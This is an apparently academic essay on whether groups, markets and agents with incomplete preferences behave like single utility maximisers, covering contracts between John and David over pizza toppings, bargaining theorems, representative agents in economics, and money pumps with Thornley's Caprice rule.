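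Wentworth and Lorell recognise this problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it. If John and David can pay each other, and we measure the payments in the same units as their utilities, the following bet works. Both give up their vetoes. David pays John 0.1 if nobody offers pepperoni while they hold anchovy, and John pays David 1.2 if somebody does. John is sure nobody will, so he expects $2.960 + 0.1 = 3.060$. David thinks there is an 8% chance of such an offer, so he expects to make 0.004 from the bet, which also brings him to 3.060.

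This bet is a kind of insurance, since both of them do better than under the veto rule whichever of them is right about the offers. It also gives David a reason to influence the offers, for example by asking a friend to come round with a pepperoni pizza. Other bets look good to both sides only because they disagree, and efficient plans contain many such bets.

### The better forecaster gets more weight

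Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

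A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always halves the cake. Below that range it always gives Bob the whole cake, and above it, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it can either halve the cake or give it all to the favoured person, but the other person never gets more than half. So for any fixed weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

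The efficient plan instead changes the weights as the group learns more. At each point, it chooses the action that maximises

$$w_J \, P_J(\text{observations}) \, E_J[u_J] + w_D \, P_D(\text{observations}) \, E_D[u_D].$$

Here $P_J(\text{observations})$ is the probability John originally gave to what the group has since seen, given what it did, and $E_J[u_J]$ is his expected utility under his own updated beliefs. The other two terms are defined the same way for David. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), states the same rule in terms of how well each player predicts the machine's inputs.

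The proof begins with the weighted sum that every efficient plan maximises. Critch and Russell treat the weights, $w_J$ and $w_D$, as the probabilities that a single agent gives to living in each of two worlds. The first works as John expects, and only John's utility counts there, while the second works as David expects, and only David's counts. Maximising this agent's expected utility is the same as maximising the weighted sum. As the agent observes more, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, which shifts the weights. If John and David have the same beliefs, the observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the weights don't change.

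For John and David, suppose that a football match will finish before the first offer arrives. The result won't affect the pizzas or the offers. John gives the home team a 90% chance of winning and David gives it 10%. If they start with equal weights, the efficient plan is:

| Result | John's weight : David's | Group's ranking, best first | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
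| Home win | 9 : 1 | sausage, pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, cheese | 3.200 | 2.864 |
| No home win | 1 : 9 | sausage, anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese | 2.816 | 3.200 |

Before the match, John's expected utility is 3.162 and David's is 3.166. A plan that ignores the football can't give both of them more than 3.08, because their expected utilities then add up to at most 6.160.

No fixed utility function over toppings describes this plan, because the plan ranks pepperoni above anchovy after a home win and below it otherwise. A function of both the topping and the football result would describe it. But an observer who inferred that function would conclude that the group cares about football, although neither John nor David does.

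John is an extreme case because he gives probability zero to being offered pepperoni while they hold anchovy. If the offer does come, his weight falls to zero and stays there. Without side payments, the efficient plan from then on is David's own, and David turns the pepperoni down, even though the contract was supposed to make this trade possible.

Critch and Russell make the demanding assumption that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If John hears that David gives the home team only a 10% chance, he might wonder what David knows about the goalkeeper. The more they learn from each other, the less they have to bet on, and the closer they come to a fixed set of weights.

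### Can a group have its own beliefs?

John and David share one pizza, so they have to change the group's ranking to settle their bet. If they were sharing money, they could settle it privately without changing the group's preferences.

The economist Robert Wilson studied groups like this in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). A syndicate makes risky decisions together and divides the proceeds. If its members have the same beliefs and divide the proceeds efficiently, the syndicate has a utility function for money. If their beliefs differ, it can still have a utility function and probabilities of its own, but only if, roughly, every member's tolerance for risk changes with wealth at the same constant rate, which is a restrictive condition.

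For example, suppose John and David each have utility $-e^{-x/10}$ for $x$ pounds, and they give each other equal weight. If the syndicate makes $X$ pounds, the efficient division is to give John about £11 more than half of it after a home win and about £11 less than half otherwise. The syndicate then ranks gambles like a single agent who has utility $-e^{-X/20}$ and thinks the home team has an even chance of winning. This division amounts to a bet of about £11 between John and David on the football, but the syndicate doesn't need a different utility function for each result.

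The pizza group can't do this, and Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general. Suppose the members and the group all maximise expected utility, with utilities that don't depend on which event happens, and the group follows its members whenever they agree about a gamble. If the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, the group can only follow one of them. In the football plan, for example, the ratio of John's weight to David's is 9 after a home win and 1/9 otherwise, but for the group to have a fixed utility function, the ratio must be the same in both cases. Because John and David have different beliefs, the ratio can stay fixed only if one of them gets no weight.

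We could avoid this conclusion by letting the group ignore some unanimous preferences. Mongin later gave a reason to do so, which he called spurious unanimity. People sometimes agree on a gamble only because they disagree about the facts. John and David both like the football plan because each expects to win. If the home team has an even chance, the plan gives John 3.008 and David 3.032 on average. Both would have done better if they had ignored the match and given up their vetoes, which gives them 3.104 and 3.056. Even the veto rule would have been better for John than the football plan.

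The football plan is efficient by the members' own beliefs, but for any single probability of a home win, their expected utilities add up to less than 6.160, so it is a poor example of a group becoming more competent by removing its gaps. Insurance against missing pepperoni offers is a better example, because its benefits don't depend on somebody being wrong.

### How much is a veto worth?

Suppose that John and David agree about the offers, and David wants to buy John's veto for money. If John gives up his veto and David keeps his own, John loses 0.064 and David gains 0.104. If we again measure payments in units of utility, any price between 0.064 and 0.104 would suit them both. John dislikes anchovy and David likes it, but each knows only the strength of his own preference. John has a reason to exaggerate his loss and David to play down his gain, so they may fail to agree on a price.

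Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. It makes the following assumptions:

- Each person knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from an interval. Every part of the interval has positive probability density.
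- The two intervals overlap, so it isn't obvious in advance who values the object more.
- Both are risk neutral.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose from doing so.
- Nobody outside the bargain subsidises it.

Under these assumptions, no rules lead to a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Suppose that both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so the possible gains from trade are 1/6. But Myerson and Satterthwaite show that whatever the rules, the average difference in value among the sales that go ahead must be at least 1/2. Selling whenever the buyer's value is higher would make it only 1/3. The best feasible rules lead to a sale only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. They secure gains of

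$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64},$$

or 84% of what is possible.

A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value $v$ asks for $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{12}$. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would benefit both.

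An outsider can solve this problem by subsidising the trade. If the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, each gets the whole gain from trade and neither can do better by lying. The outsider must cover the difference between the two payments, which averages 1/6, as much as the average gain from trade. The theorem shows that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

Two of the assumptions matter particularly for John and David. The first is that values vary continuously. If they can take only a few levels, efficient trade may be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, the two trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

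The theorem also depends on one person owning the whole object. Suppose instead that each owns half, and their values are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both can name a value, and whoever names more can buy the other's half for a third of the amount they named. Neither knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so the temptations to overstate and understate cancel out, and each does best by naming their true value. Neither expects to lose by taking part. John and David's situation is somewhat similar, because each has a veto that the other would like removed. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when efficient trade is possible with two people and two assets, which is closer to a swap of vetoes than the sale of one object is.

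The lottery contract avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how strongly the members feel. It is also efficient for any utilities with the same rankings, because some pair of weights always ties pepperoni with anchovy, and mushroom comes below the tie since both members prefer pepperoni to it. So if John and David know each other's rankings, they can still gain from the lottery even if secrecy about how strongly they feel spoils a sale of vetoes for money.

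### Which contract should they sign?

The lottery contract isn't the only one that helps them both. Suppose John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability $q$. Compared with the veto rule, John gains $0.144q - 0.064$ and David gains $0.104 - 0.072q$. Neither loses as long as $q$ is at least 4/9, so they have many contracts to choose from:

| Contract | $q$ | John's gain | David's gain |
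|---|---|---|---|
| The least John would accept | 4/9 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Lottery that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed | 7/9 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38/45 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| Nash | 17/18 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Both always give up their vetoes | 1 | 0.080 | 0.032 |

Which contract gives the members equal gains, and so looks fair, depends on the arbitrary scales used for their utilities. Doubling all of David's utilities would move the equal-gains contract from $q = 7/9$ to $q = 17/18$.

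In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't depend on the scales. It maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each gets if they fail to agree, which here is what the veto rule gives them. Nash's solution gives John 3.096 and David 3.060. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another scale-independent solution in 1975. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain without making the other worse off. That maximum is 0.072 for David and 0.096 for John, though for John to gain that much, David would sometimes have to let the group trade anchovy for mushroom as well. The Kalai–Smorodinsky contract gives each of them 60% of his maximum.

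All of these contracts remove the strongly incomplete triple, and John and David both prefer any of the middle three to no contract. But John prefers a higher $q$ and David a lower one, and each may hold out, hoping the other will give in. If neither knows how much the other has to gain, holding out may even be sensible.

Delay greatly reduces the members' expected gain, because both can gain only while they hold cheese, and there is a four-in-five chance that the first offer will replace it. If they still have cheese and two offers remain, giving up both vetoes is worth 0.04 to each. The prospect of signing just after the first offer is therefore worth only 0.008 to each, compared with 0.048 for signing the lottery contract before it. So the gaps can remain even though both members want to close them.

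### Keeping the promise

Suppose John and David have both promised to give up their vetoes. They hold mushroom, and the last offer is to swap it for anchovy. Accepting would lower John's utility by 1, and David can't do anything for him afterwards, so John now wants his veto back.

If John and David can break their promises freely, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping his own veto, whatever the other does, so they return to the veto rule.

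The members might keep their word if they expect to share many more pizzas. Under the lottery contract, each gains 0.048 per game, but a member can lose 1 by keeping his promise on the last offer. If one breach would permanently return the group to the veto rule, a member benefits from keeping that promise only if he expects at least 21 more games. They also need to draw the lottery in public, or David could falsely claim that the draw had let him keep his veto.

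Bets make an agreement harder to keep. Critch and Russell note that their kind of contract helps only if the members stay willing to uphold it after its bets have been settled. David was happy with the plan before the match because he thought a home win was unlikely. After a home win, he expects 2.864 from following John's ranking and would get 3.024 if they went back to the veto rule, so he has a reason to abandon the plan.

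A court, a deposit or a machine that neither member can reprogram could enforce the contract. The problem also disappears if a designer chooses the group's trade policy in advance, because the members can then never take back their vetoes. This is one of the cases Wentworth and Lorell have in mind.

### Is it worth the trouble?

If pepperoni is worth £1 more than mushroom to each of them, the lottery contract is worth less than 5p each. John and David could easily spend more than that working out the probabilities, even without a lawyer. A full policy is longer and may need up to twenty answers for each remaining offer, or more if the answers depend on the football. When drafting a contract costs more than the contract is worth, members who care only about the results should leave their preferences incomplete. Strongly incomplete preferences can therefore be stable even when a contract that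 cost nothing to draft would improve on them.

The calculation is different if one contract covers many decisions. Over a hundred games, the same lottery would be worth £4.80 to each of them. So we should expect groups to first close the gaps that come up often or involve large stakes, and perhaps never close the others.

The members may also dislike the lottery. Expected utility here depends only on the final pizza, but David might resent having a random number decide whether he can object. If using the lottery lowers each member's utility by 0.05, the contract is no longer worth signing. In the pizza game, they can use a rule about timing instead. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his only on the last offer, John gains 0.032 and David gains 0.056. The chance of anchovy rises slightly, from 21 to 22 in 125, so the rule wouldn't suit John if he disliked anchovy much more.

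A rule about timing won't help if the members value the vetoes themselves. John may care about having a say in what he eats as well as about what he eats. "Pepperoni, chosen together" and "pepperoni, under a contract" are then different outcomes, and having a say may matter more to him than any better pizza a contract could get him.

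## Does a market act as a single utility maximiser?

Wentworth's doubts about utility functions began with financial markets. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), he recalls concluding that even an ideal market has no utility function, after he came across a result that economists call the non-existence of a representative agent. He had been looking for a market's utility function because economists hold that nobody can reliably take money out of an efficient market, and people often take coherence theorems to imply that a system maximises expected utility if nobody can pump money out of it.

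Markets are a good test of the argument about contracts, because traders already buy insurance and make side deals every day, whereas John and David had to invent a way to trade their vetoes. If contracts turn any group into a single utility maximiser, they should turn a market into one.

### The same shares at two different rates

Wentworth's explanation is that a market's choices depend on its history. Suppose the traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They might now exchange Apple for Google at one to one or at two to one, depending on how they got there. Wentworth had no worked example of two such paths, but we can construct a small one.

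One trader always keeps five-sixths of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and a second trader does the reverse. They start equally rich, with 100 shares of each company between them, and trade one Apple share for one Google share. Then they receive 50 more shares of each company. If they split the new shares evenly, the rate stays at one to one. If the first trader gets them all, she has more to spend on Apple, and the rate rises to about 1.9 Google shares for each Apple share. An outsider who offers 15 Google shares for 10 Apple shares will find a seller in the first case but not in the second, although the traders hold 150 shares of each company in both cases.

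*Why Subagents?* calls the division of wealth hidden state, an internal variable that changes as the system makes choices and affects later ones. Someone who sees only the total holdings can't tell which offers the market will accept.

### New York, Boston and who has the money

Wentworth removes this kind of path dependence by splitting states. If a system's later choices depend on how it reached a state, we count that state as two. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but prefers Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Once the outcome includes where the traveller came from, these preferences no longer conflict. (We have to split Boston as well as New York. Otherwise a chain of preferences would lead from "New York from Philadelphia" through Boston to "New York from Washington".)

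The traveller now has a preference gap between the two versions of New York, but can still be described as a utility maximiser. Nobody can offer to change where the traveller came from, so we can assign a utility of 1 to the preferred city on each route and 0 to the other. This utility function predicts every choice the traveller makes.

A market's outcomes have to specify who holds what. Wentworth points out that traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market can't prefer one distribution to another. Any trader who would lose wealth in a transfer vetoes it. Treating each distribution as a separate state therefore removes the path dependence from the market's preferences but makes them incomplete.

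Suppose one trader has £16 and another has £2. Both would like an extra pound, so the market prefers £17 and £3 to £16 and £2. But it has a gap between each of these distributions and the one in which the first trader has £2 and the second has £16, so the three form a strongly incomplete triple. These gaps matter more than the traveller's because the distribution of wealth, unlike the traveller's route, can still change. A deal with an outsider may enrich either trader. If an outsider pays $5,000 for five Apple shares, for instance, the offer doesn't determine which traders sell or how they divide the money.

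### Two buyers and two summers

A small case shows that total purchases may fit no utility function. One person buys only rice and another buys only wheat. Prices and incomes depend on the weather:

| | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a kilo of rice | £2 | £1 |
| Price of a kilo of wheat | £1 | £2 |
| Rice buyer's money | £16 | £2 |
| Wheat buyer's money | £2 | £16 |
| What they buy between them | 8 kg rice, 2 kg wheat | 2 kg rice, 8 kg wheat |
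| Cost of buying what they buy in the other summer | £12 | £12 |

If a single shopper with £18 made both sets of purchases and always wanted more of something, no fixed utility function could explain both choices. In the dry summer, this shopper could buy 2 kg of rice and 8 kg of wheat and have £6 left to buy more, so choosing 8 kg of rice and 2 kg of wheat shows a strict preference for that combination. In the wet summer, the same reasoning shows the opposite preference. Each actual buyer's own behaviour, however, is consistent.

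The two summers violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Jackson and Yariv (2018) note in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand can violate this axiom even when every individual's demand satisfies it.

The problem here arises only because the buyers' shares of the money change. If the rice buyer's share were always $s$, the buyers' total purchases would maximise $r^s w^{1-s}$, where $r$ and $w$ are the kilos of rice and wheat. Her share is 8/9 in the dry summer and 1/9 in the wet one, so the total purchases maximise a different utility function each summer. More generally, if each person's purchases grow in proportion to their wealth and everyone's share of the total wealth stays fixed, some utility function fits the total purchases at all prices.

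### Six pounds left over

Soares published his reply to Wentworth in 2023, as a stylised dialogue based on a conversation more than a year earlier. His first point is that a market doesn't need preferences over total holdings. It could have preferences over who gets what, and value a gain to Alice differently from the same gain to Bob. Wentworth answers that a market would still turn down certain gains. Suppose it gets two offers:

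- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would give them two free peppers. Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. If they can't pay each other, they can still agree in advance on which offers to accept. Suppose they will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Both are better off if they agree beforehand to accept either one.

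The rice and wheat buyers can do something similar. Suppose dry and wet summers are equally likely, and the buyers sign a contract before they know which is coming. They agree to buy 2 kg of rice and 8 kg of wheat if the summer is dry, and 8 kg of rice and 2 kg of wheat if it is wet. Each of them still has an even chance of getting 8 kg or 2 kg of their own grain. But the shopping now costs £12 instead of £18, so they have £6 left over whatever the weather.

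Somebody who arranged this contract could keep most of the £6 as a fee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore challenge economists to explain why, if markets have no representative agent, nobody has got rich by arranging such contracts. They expect that most of the work would be in designing contracts with obvious benefits and marketing them.

The two summers don't have to be equally likely. If dry summers are rarer, the buyers can make the exchange in every dry summer and use a lottery to make it in just enough of the wet ones. The method also works for longer cycles, in which each situation's purchases were affordable in the next, and the last situation's were affordable in the first. In each situation, the group buys what it would otherwise have bought in the one before, which never costs more and in at least one situation costs less. An efficient plan therefore can't contain such a cycle. The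 economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases without such a cycle fits a utility function. So if the traders can contract over every situation, Soares is right that their total purchases will look like those of a single maximiser.

This argument assumes that the traders agree about the probabilities and that the weather doesn't change their tastes. They also have to sign before they know whether the summer will be dry. Once they know it will be, the rice buyer can expect £16 and has no reason to share it, just as John has no reason to sign after the group has got a mushroom pizza.

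In the dialogue, Wentworth says the reply has changed his mind somewhat, but he still holds that today's systems often lack such coordination. The organs of a body don't make side deals over energy, and people in real financial markets often coordinate badly. Soares agrees that many present systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking sure gains. One reader added that side payments may need a long chain of intermediaries, each of whom has to benefit, and compared this to a medieval French villager trying to send ten dollars to a villager in China.

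### How prices can replace a contract

The buyers may not need a special contract if they can trade claims on money in each kind of summer. One claim pays £1 if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet, and the other does the reverse. Economists call markets complete when people can trade such claims for every situation that might arise. (This is a different use of the word from complete preferences.)

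Suppose each buyer's utility is the logarithm of the grain they get, and the two summers are equally likely. Since the buyers have £18 between them in either summer, the two claims have the same price. The rice buyer sells £7 of her dry-summer money for £7 in wet summers, and the wheat buyer does the opposite, so each has £9 in either summer. Together they buy 4.5 kg of rice and 9 kg of wheat in a dry summer, and 9 kg of rice and 4.5 kg of wheat in a wet one. Each summer's purchases would cost £22.50 at the other summer's prices, which is more than the £18 they have, so the conflict has gone. Together, the buyers now maximise $\log r + \log w$.

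Each buyer only bought insurance, and nobody had to design a group utility function or bargain over its weights. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, more generally, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, as any efficient plan does, under standard assumptions that include concave utility functions. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra pound, so people who start with more wealth tend to get more weight.

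For our buyers, weights are proportional to wealth. Suppose the rice buyer's income is £16 in a dry summer and £8 in a wet one, while the wheat buyer's is £2 and £10. The rice buyer owns £24 of the £36 in claims, so she gets two-thirds of the weight and has £12 to spend in either summer. The market now maximises $2\log r + \log w$. In a dry summer, it buys 6 kg of each grain. With equal weights, it bought 4.5 kg of rice and 9 kg of wheat at the same prices and with the same £18.

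George Constantinides applied this idea to asset prices in 1982. If markets are complete and investors share the same beliefs, we can replace them all with one composite investor who owns everything, and asset prices stay the same. When the investors all consume a single good, the composite investor's utility from a total amount $C$ is

$$U(C) = \max_{c_1+\dots+c_n=C}\ \sum_i w_i\,u_i(c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the amount that person $i$ gets and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The formula divides the total in the best way for those weights. A transfer of wealth before trading begins may change the weights and give the composite investor a different utility function.

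### What economists mean by a representative agent

Economists often deny that a representative agent exists, but usually for reasons unrelated to missed profits. The term has several meanings, and in its loosest sense it is a modelling shortcut. *We Beg to Differ* (Clement 2009) describes economists who use representative agents as "essentially assuming that everyone was average". Such a model may be a poor guide to inequality, but that doesn't show whether the real market has a utility function.

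In 1953, William Gorman asked more precisely when total demand depends only on prices and total wealth, however people divide that wealth. As Jackson and Yariv explain, this requires everyone to spend an extra pound in the same way. Suppose one person needs 4 kg of rice and another needs 4 kg of wheat, and both divide the rest of their money equally between the two grains. Moving a pound from one person to the other then leaves total demand unchanged, as long as both can still afford what they need. Our earlier rice and wheat buyers fail this condition, because one spends an extra pound on rice and the other spends it on wheat. They fail it even when they are fully insured and have a joint utility function.

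Jackson and Yariv instead consider a family of utility functions that differ only in some characteristic, such as patience or attitude to risk. They require a representative agent to belong to the same family as the people it represents. When people consume their own goods, the agent's utility from the average amount must also equal a weighted average of the people's utilities, however the goods are divided. Jackson and Yariv prove that this is possible only if utility is linear in the goods, with the same slopes for everyone. This rules out logarithms and most other functions that economists use.

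This condition is much stricter than Negishi's because it must hold for every way of dividing the goods. Suppose two people have £18 between them, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their money. Their utilities add up to $\log 81$ if they have £9 each, but $\log 32$ if one has £16 and the other £2. The total is £18 in both cases, so no function of the total can equal both sums. The composite investor avoids this problem because its utility function counts only the best division.

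When people share what they consume, as John and David do, Jackson and Yariv's condition is weaker but still excludes most standard families of utility functions. One example they give is the family with constant relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion measures how cautious someone is about gambles over a given fraction of their wealth. If one person's is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8, the average of their utility functions has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when the shared reward is 1, but about 0.24 when it is 100. The average is therefore outside the family, but it is still a utility function. Jackson and Yariv note that a representative agent exists for shared consumption if we allow it to have any concave utility function.

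| Meaning of "representative agent" | When one exists | The insured rice and wheat buyers |
|---|---|---|
| An average person who stands in for everybody | Whenever a modeller assumes one | A poor description, since neither buys both grains |
| A buyer who matches total demand however people divide the wealth | Everyone spends an extra pound alike | None |
| An agent from the members' own family of utility functions (Jackson and Yariv, for private goods) | Utility is linear, with the same slopes for everyone | None |
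| Any single utility function that fits total purchases, for given starting wealth | Complete markets and shared beliefs are enough, under standard assumptions | $\log r + \log w$ |

Wentworth's original question was about the last row, but the theorem that shares its name with his claim belongs to the third. Commenters under *Why Subagents?* noticed the difference. Two people reported searching the economics literature and finding no general proof that markets lack a coherent utility function, only a paper that ruled out utility functions of a restricted form. One of them later gave a 90% probability that economists use "representative agent" to mean that a market's preferences resemble a typical individual's, and that the term doesn't cover the wider question.

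They were right about Jackson and Yariv's theorem but wrong to suggest that economists ignore the wider question. Gorman's condition concerns total demand and doesn't require the representative buyer to resemble any actual buyer. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that total demand may fit no utility function, as with the two summers. But Negishi and Constantinides showed that a market does have one when it is complete and its participants share the same beliefs.

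The distinction also limits Wentworth and Lorell's challenge. The insured buyers have no representative agent in Gorman's sense or in Jackson and Yariv's, yet they have made every trade that would benefit them both. So an economist can deny that representative agents exist without having missed a way to get rich. Only a conflict like the one between the two uninsured summers indicates unclaimed money, and only if people could have signed a contract in time.

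### Risks that nobody insures

Many risks have no market. People can't easily insure their future wages, for example, partly because an insurer can't tell how hard they will look for work. If the rice and wheat buyers can't trade claims on the weather, their purchases are again those in the original table. An economist who tried to explain these purchases as one shopper's choices would have to conclude that the shopper prefers rice in dry summers and wheat in wet ones.

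Something similar happens in larger models. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) modelled an economy in which people differ, capital markets are incomplete and labour is indivisible, so that people can't finely adjust how much they work. A single household would need an unstable or non-concave utility function to reproduce this economy's total employment, consumption and wages. An and colleagues report that economists often find the same when they fit a single household to aggregate data from the United States. Missing insurance and indivisible labour together can therefore produce this pattern, though the model doesn't prove that missing insurance causes it in the real data.

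A market can still look like a single maximiser when its buyers are only partly insured. Suppose each of our buyers can move at most £4 from their good summer to their bad one. The rice buyer then has £12 in a dry summer and £6 in a wet one, which buys 6 kg of rice either way. The wheat buyer likewise gets 6 kg of wheat in both. A utility function fits these purchases because the market buys the same thing in both summers. With any less insurance, the conflict returns. If the limit is £3, for example, the two buyers together spend £18 in a dry summer on 6.5 kg of rice and 5 kg of wheat, when the wet-summer purchases would have cost only £16.50.

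But at £4 they could still gain from more insurance. With logarithmic utility, each would rather move the full £7 and have an equal chance of getting 4.5 kg or 9 kg than get 6 kg for certain.

Wentworth and Lorell offer "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences" as an alternative title for economists. The title summarises Negishi's and Constantinides's results well if we take the starting wealth as given and the traders share the same beliefs. The resulting preferences rank total goods using the weights that the starting wealth produced. If the traders' beliefs differ, the weights may depend on events, as they did with the football match.

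Complete markets don't give the traders a shared preference about how the starting wealth is divided. The rice buyer would like to start with more of the £36, the wheat buyer would like her to start with less, and no trade between them will settle this. They could have insured against a poor start only by signing a contract before either knew who would be rich. People whose wealth depends on the family they were born into would have had to sign before birth.

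## Does a system that keeps its gaps do worse by its own standards?

A contract needs members who each stand to gain from it, but a single agent with gaps in its preferences has nobody to bargain with. An argument for closing those gaps therefore has to show that keeping them will leave the agent with something it likes less than what it could have had. The usual argument uses money pumps, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

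### Two short money pumps

Suppose Nina is choosing for herself and has the preferences that John and David have as a group. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

In the souring pump, Nina starts with pepperoni. Somebody offers her anchovy for it and, if she accepts, mushroom for the anchovy. If she swaps freely whenever she has no preference, she may accept both offers and end up with mushroom, even though she could have kept the pepperoni. In the sweetening pump, she starts with mushroom. Somebody offers her anchovy for it and, if she accepts, pepperoni for the anchovy. If she swaps only for something she prefers, she refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom, although two swaps would have got her pepperoni.

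| How Nina chooses | Souring pump: pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Sweetening pump: mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps freely across gaps, one offer at a time | may end with mushroom | may end with mushroom |
| Veto rule | keeps pepperoni | keeps mushroom |
| Caprice Rule | pepperoni or anchovy | anchovy or pepperoni |

The veto rule therefore protects her from the souring pump but not from the sweetening pump. The sweetening pump can happen without an adversary, whenever the only route to an improvement goes through an option she can't compare with what she has.

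### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell with a different rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. Under Caprice, Nina rules out any sequence of trades whose result is worse than that of another sequence open to her, and picks freely among the rest. One result counts as worse than another if none of her possible utility functions ranks it higher and at least one ranks it lower.

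In the souring pump, this rules out finishing with mushroom, because she could have kept pepperoni. In the sweetening pump, it rules out keeping the mushroom, because she could get pepperoni, so she has to accept the anchovy and can then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. She avoids both losses without ranking anchovy against the other two.

The rule requires Nina to remember what she has turned down. When she holds anchovy and somebody offers her mushroom, she must refuse if she gave up pepperoni for the anchovy, but she may accept if she had anchovy from the start. Gustafsson objects to this. His argument for completeness assumes that a choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. Once the pepperoni is gone, nothing Nina can still get is better than mushroom, so he thinks she has no reason to refuse it.

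Thornley is willing to grant that she has no such reason. He is arguing against the prediction that advanced AI systems will become utility maximisers because they would otherwise pursue dominated strategies. If they can avoid dominated strategies by following Caprice, the prediction doesn't follow, whether or not Caprice is fully rational. He also points out that Nina uses her memory only to settle choices on which she has no preference. Someone with circular preferences, like the majority of John, David and Maria, can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but will at some point have to refuse a swap they prefer.

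### When Nina doesn't know what comes next

Wentworth's main objection is that Caprice requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. When somebody offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't yet know whether anybody will offer them pepperoni for the anchovy.

Thornley answers that Nina can evaluate plans as lotteries. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a pepperoni offer will follow. If she plans to accept it with probability $p$, then taking the anchovy gives her pepperoni with probability $0.5p$ and anchovy otherwise. She compares this lottery with keeping the mushroom and chooses whichever she prefers. If she has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same method works for longer sequences with more possible offers.

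Nina may also not realise that a further offer is possible. She might then keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni, but Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Since she doesn't know what she missed, missing it gives her no reason to change her preferences. Complete preferences wouldn't protect her either, because she could make the same mistake if she counted mushroom and anchovy as equally good.

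### A designer who looks ahead

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but he gives an example in which completing them doesn't reduce the chance of a dominated result.

The agent chooses between mushroom and anchovy without knowing which of two equally likely situations it is in. In the first, choosing anchovy leads to an offer of mushroom with a voucher. In the second, choosing mushroom leads to an offer of anchovy with a voucher. The agent gets a dominated result if it chooses mushroom in the first situation or anchovy in the second. If it chooses mushroom with probability $q$, the chance of this is

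$$0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5.$$

Committing the agent to mushroom or to anchovy changes only $q$, so the chance stays at 0.5. If the first situation instead has probability 0.6, always choosing anchovy reduces the chance to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and the agent could then follow Caprice.

However, this calculation leaves out the second choice. Suppose the agent picks its first pizza by tossing a fair coin and then follows the veto rule. It refuses both vouchers and ends up with plain mushroom half the time and plain anchovy half the time. If the designer commits it to accept either voucher offer, it still gets each topping half the time, but half of its pizzas now come with a voucher. The agent is better off, although the chance of a dominated result is still 0.5. We can describe the new behaviour with a complete ranking in which the two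 plain pizzas tie and the two pizzas with vouchers tie above them. So a designer can gain by completing the preferences even in Thornley's symmetrical case.

### What makes one gamble worse than another?

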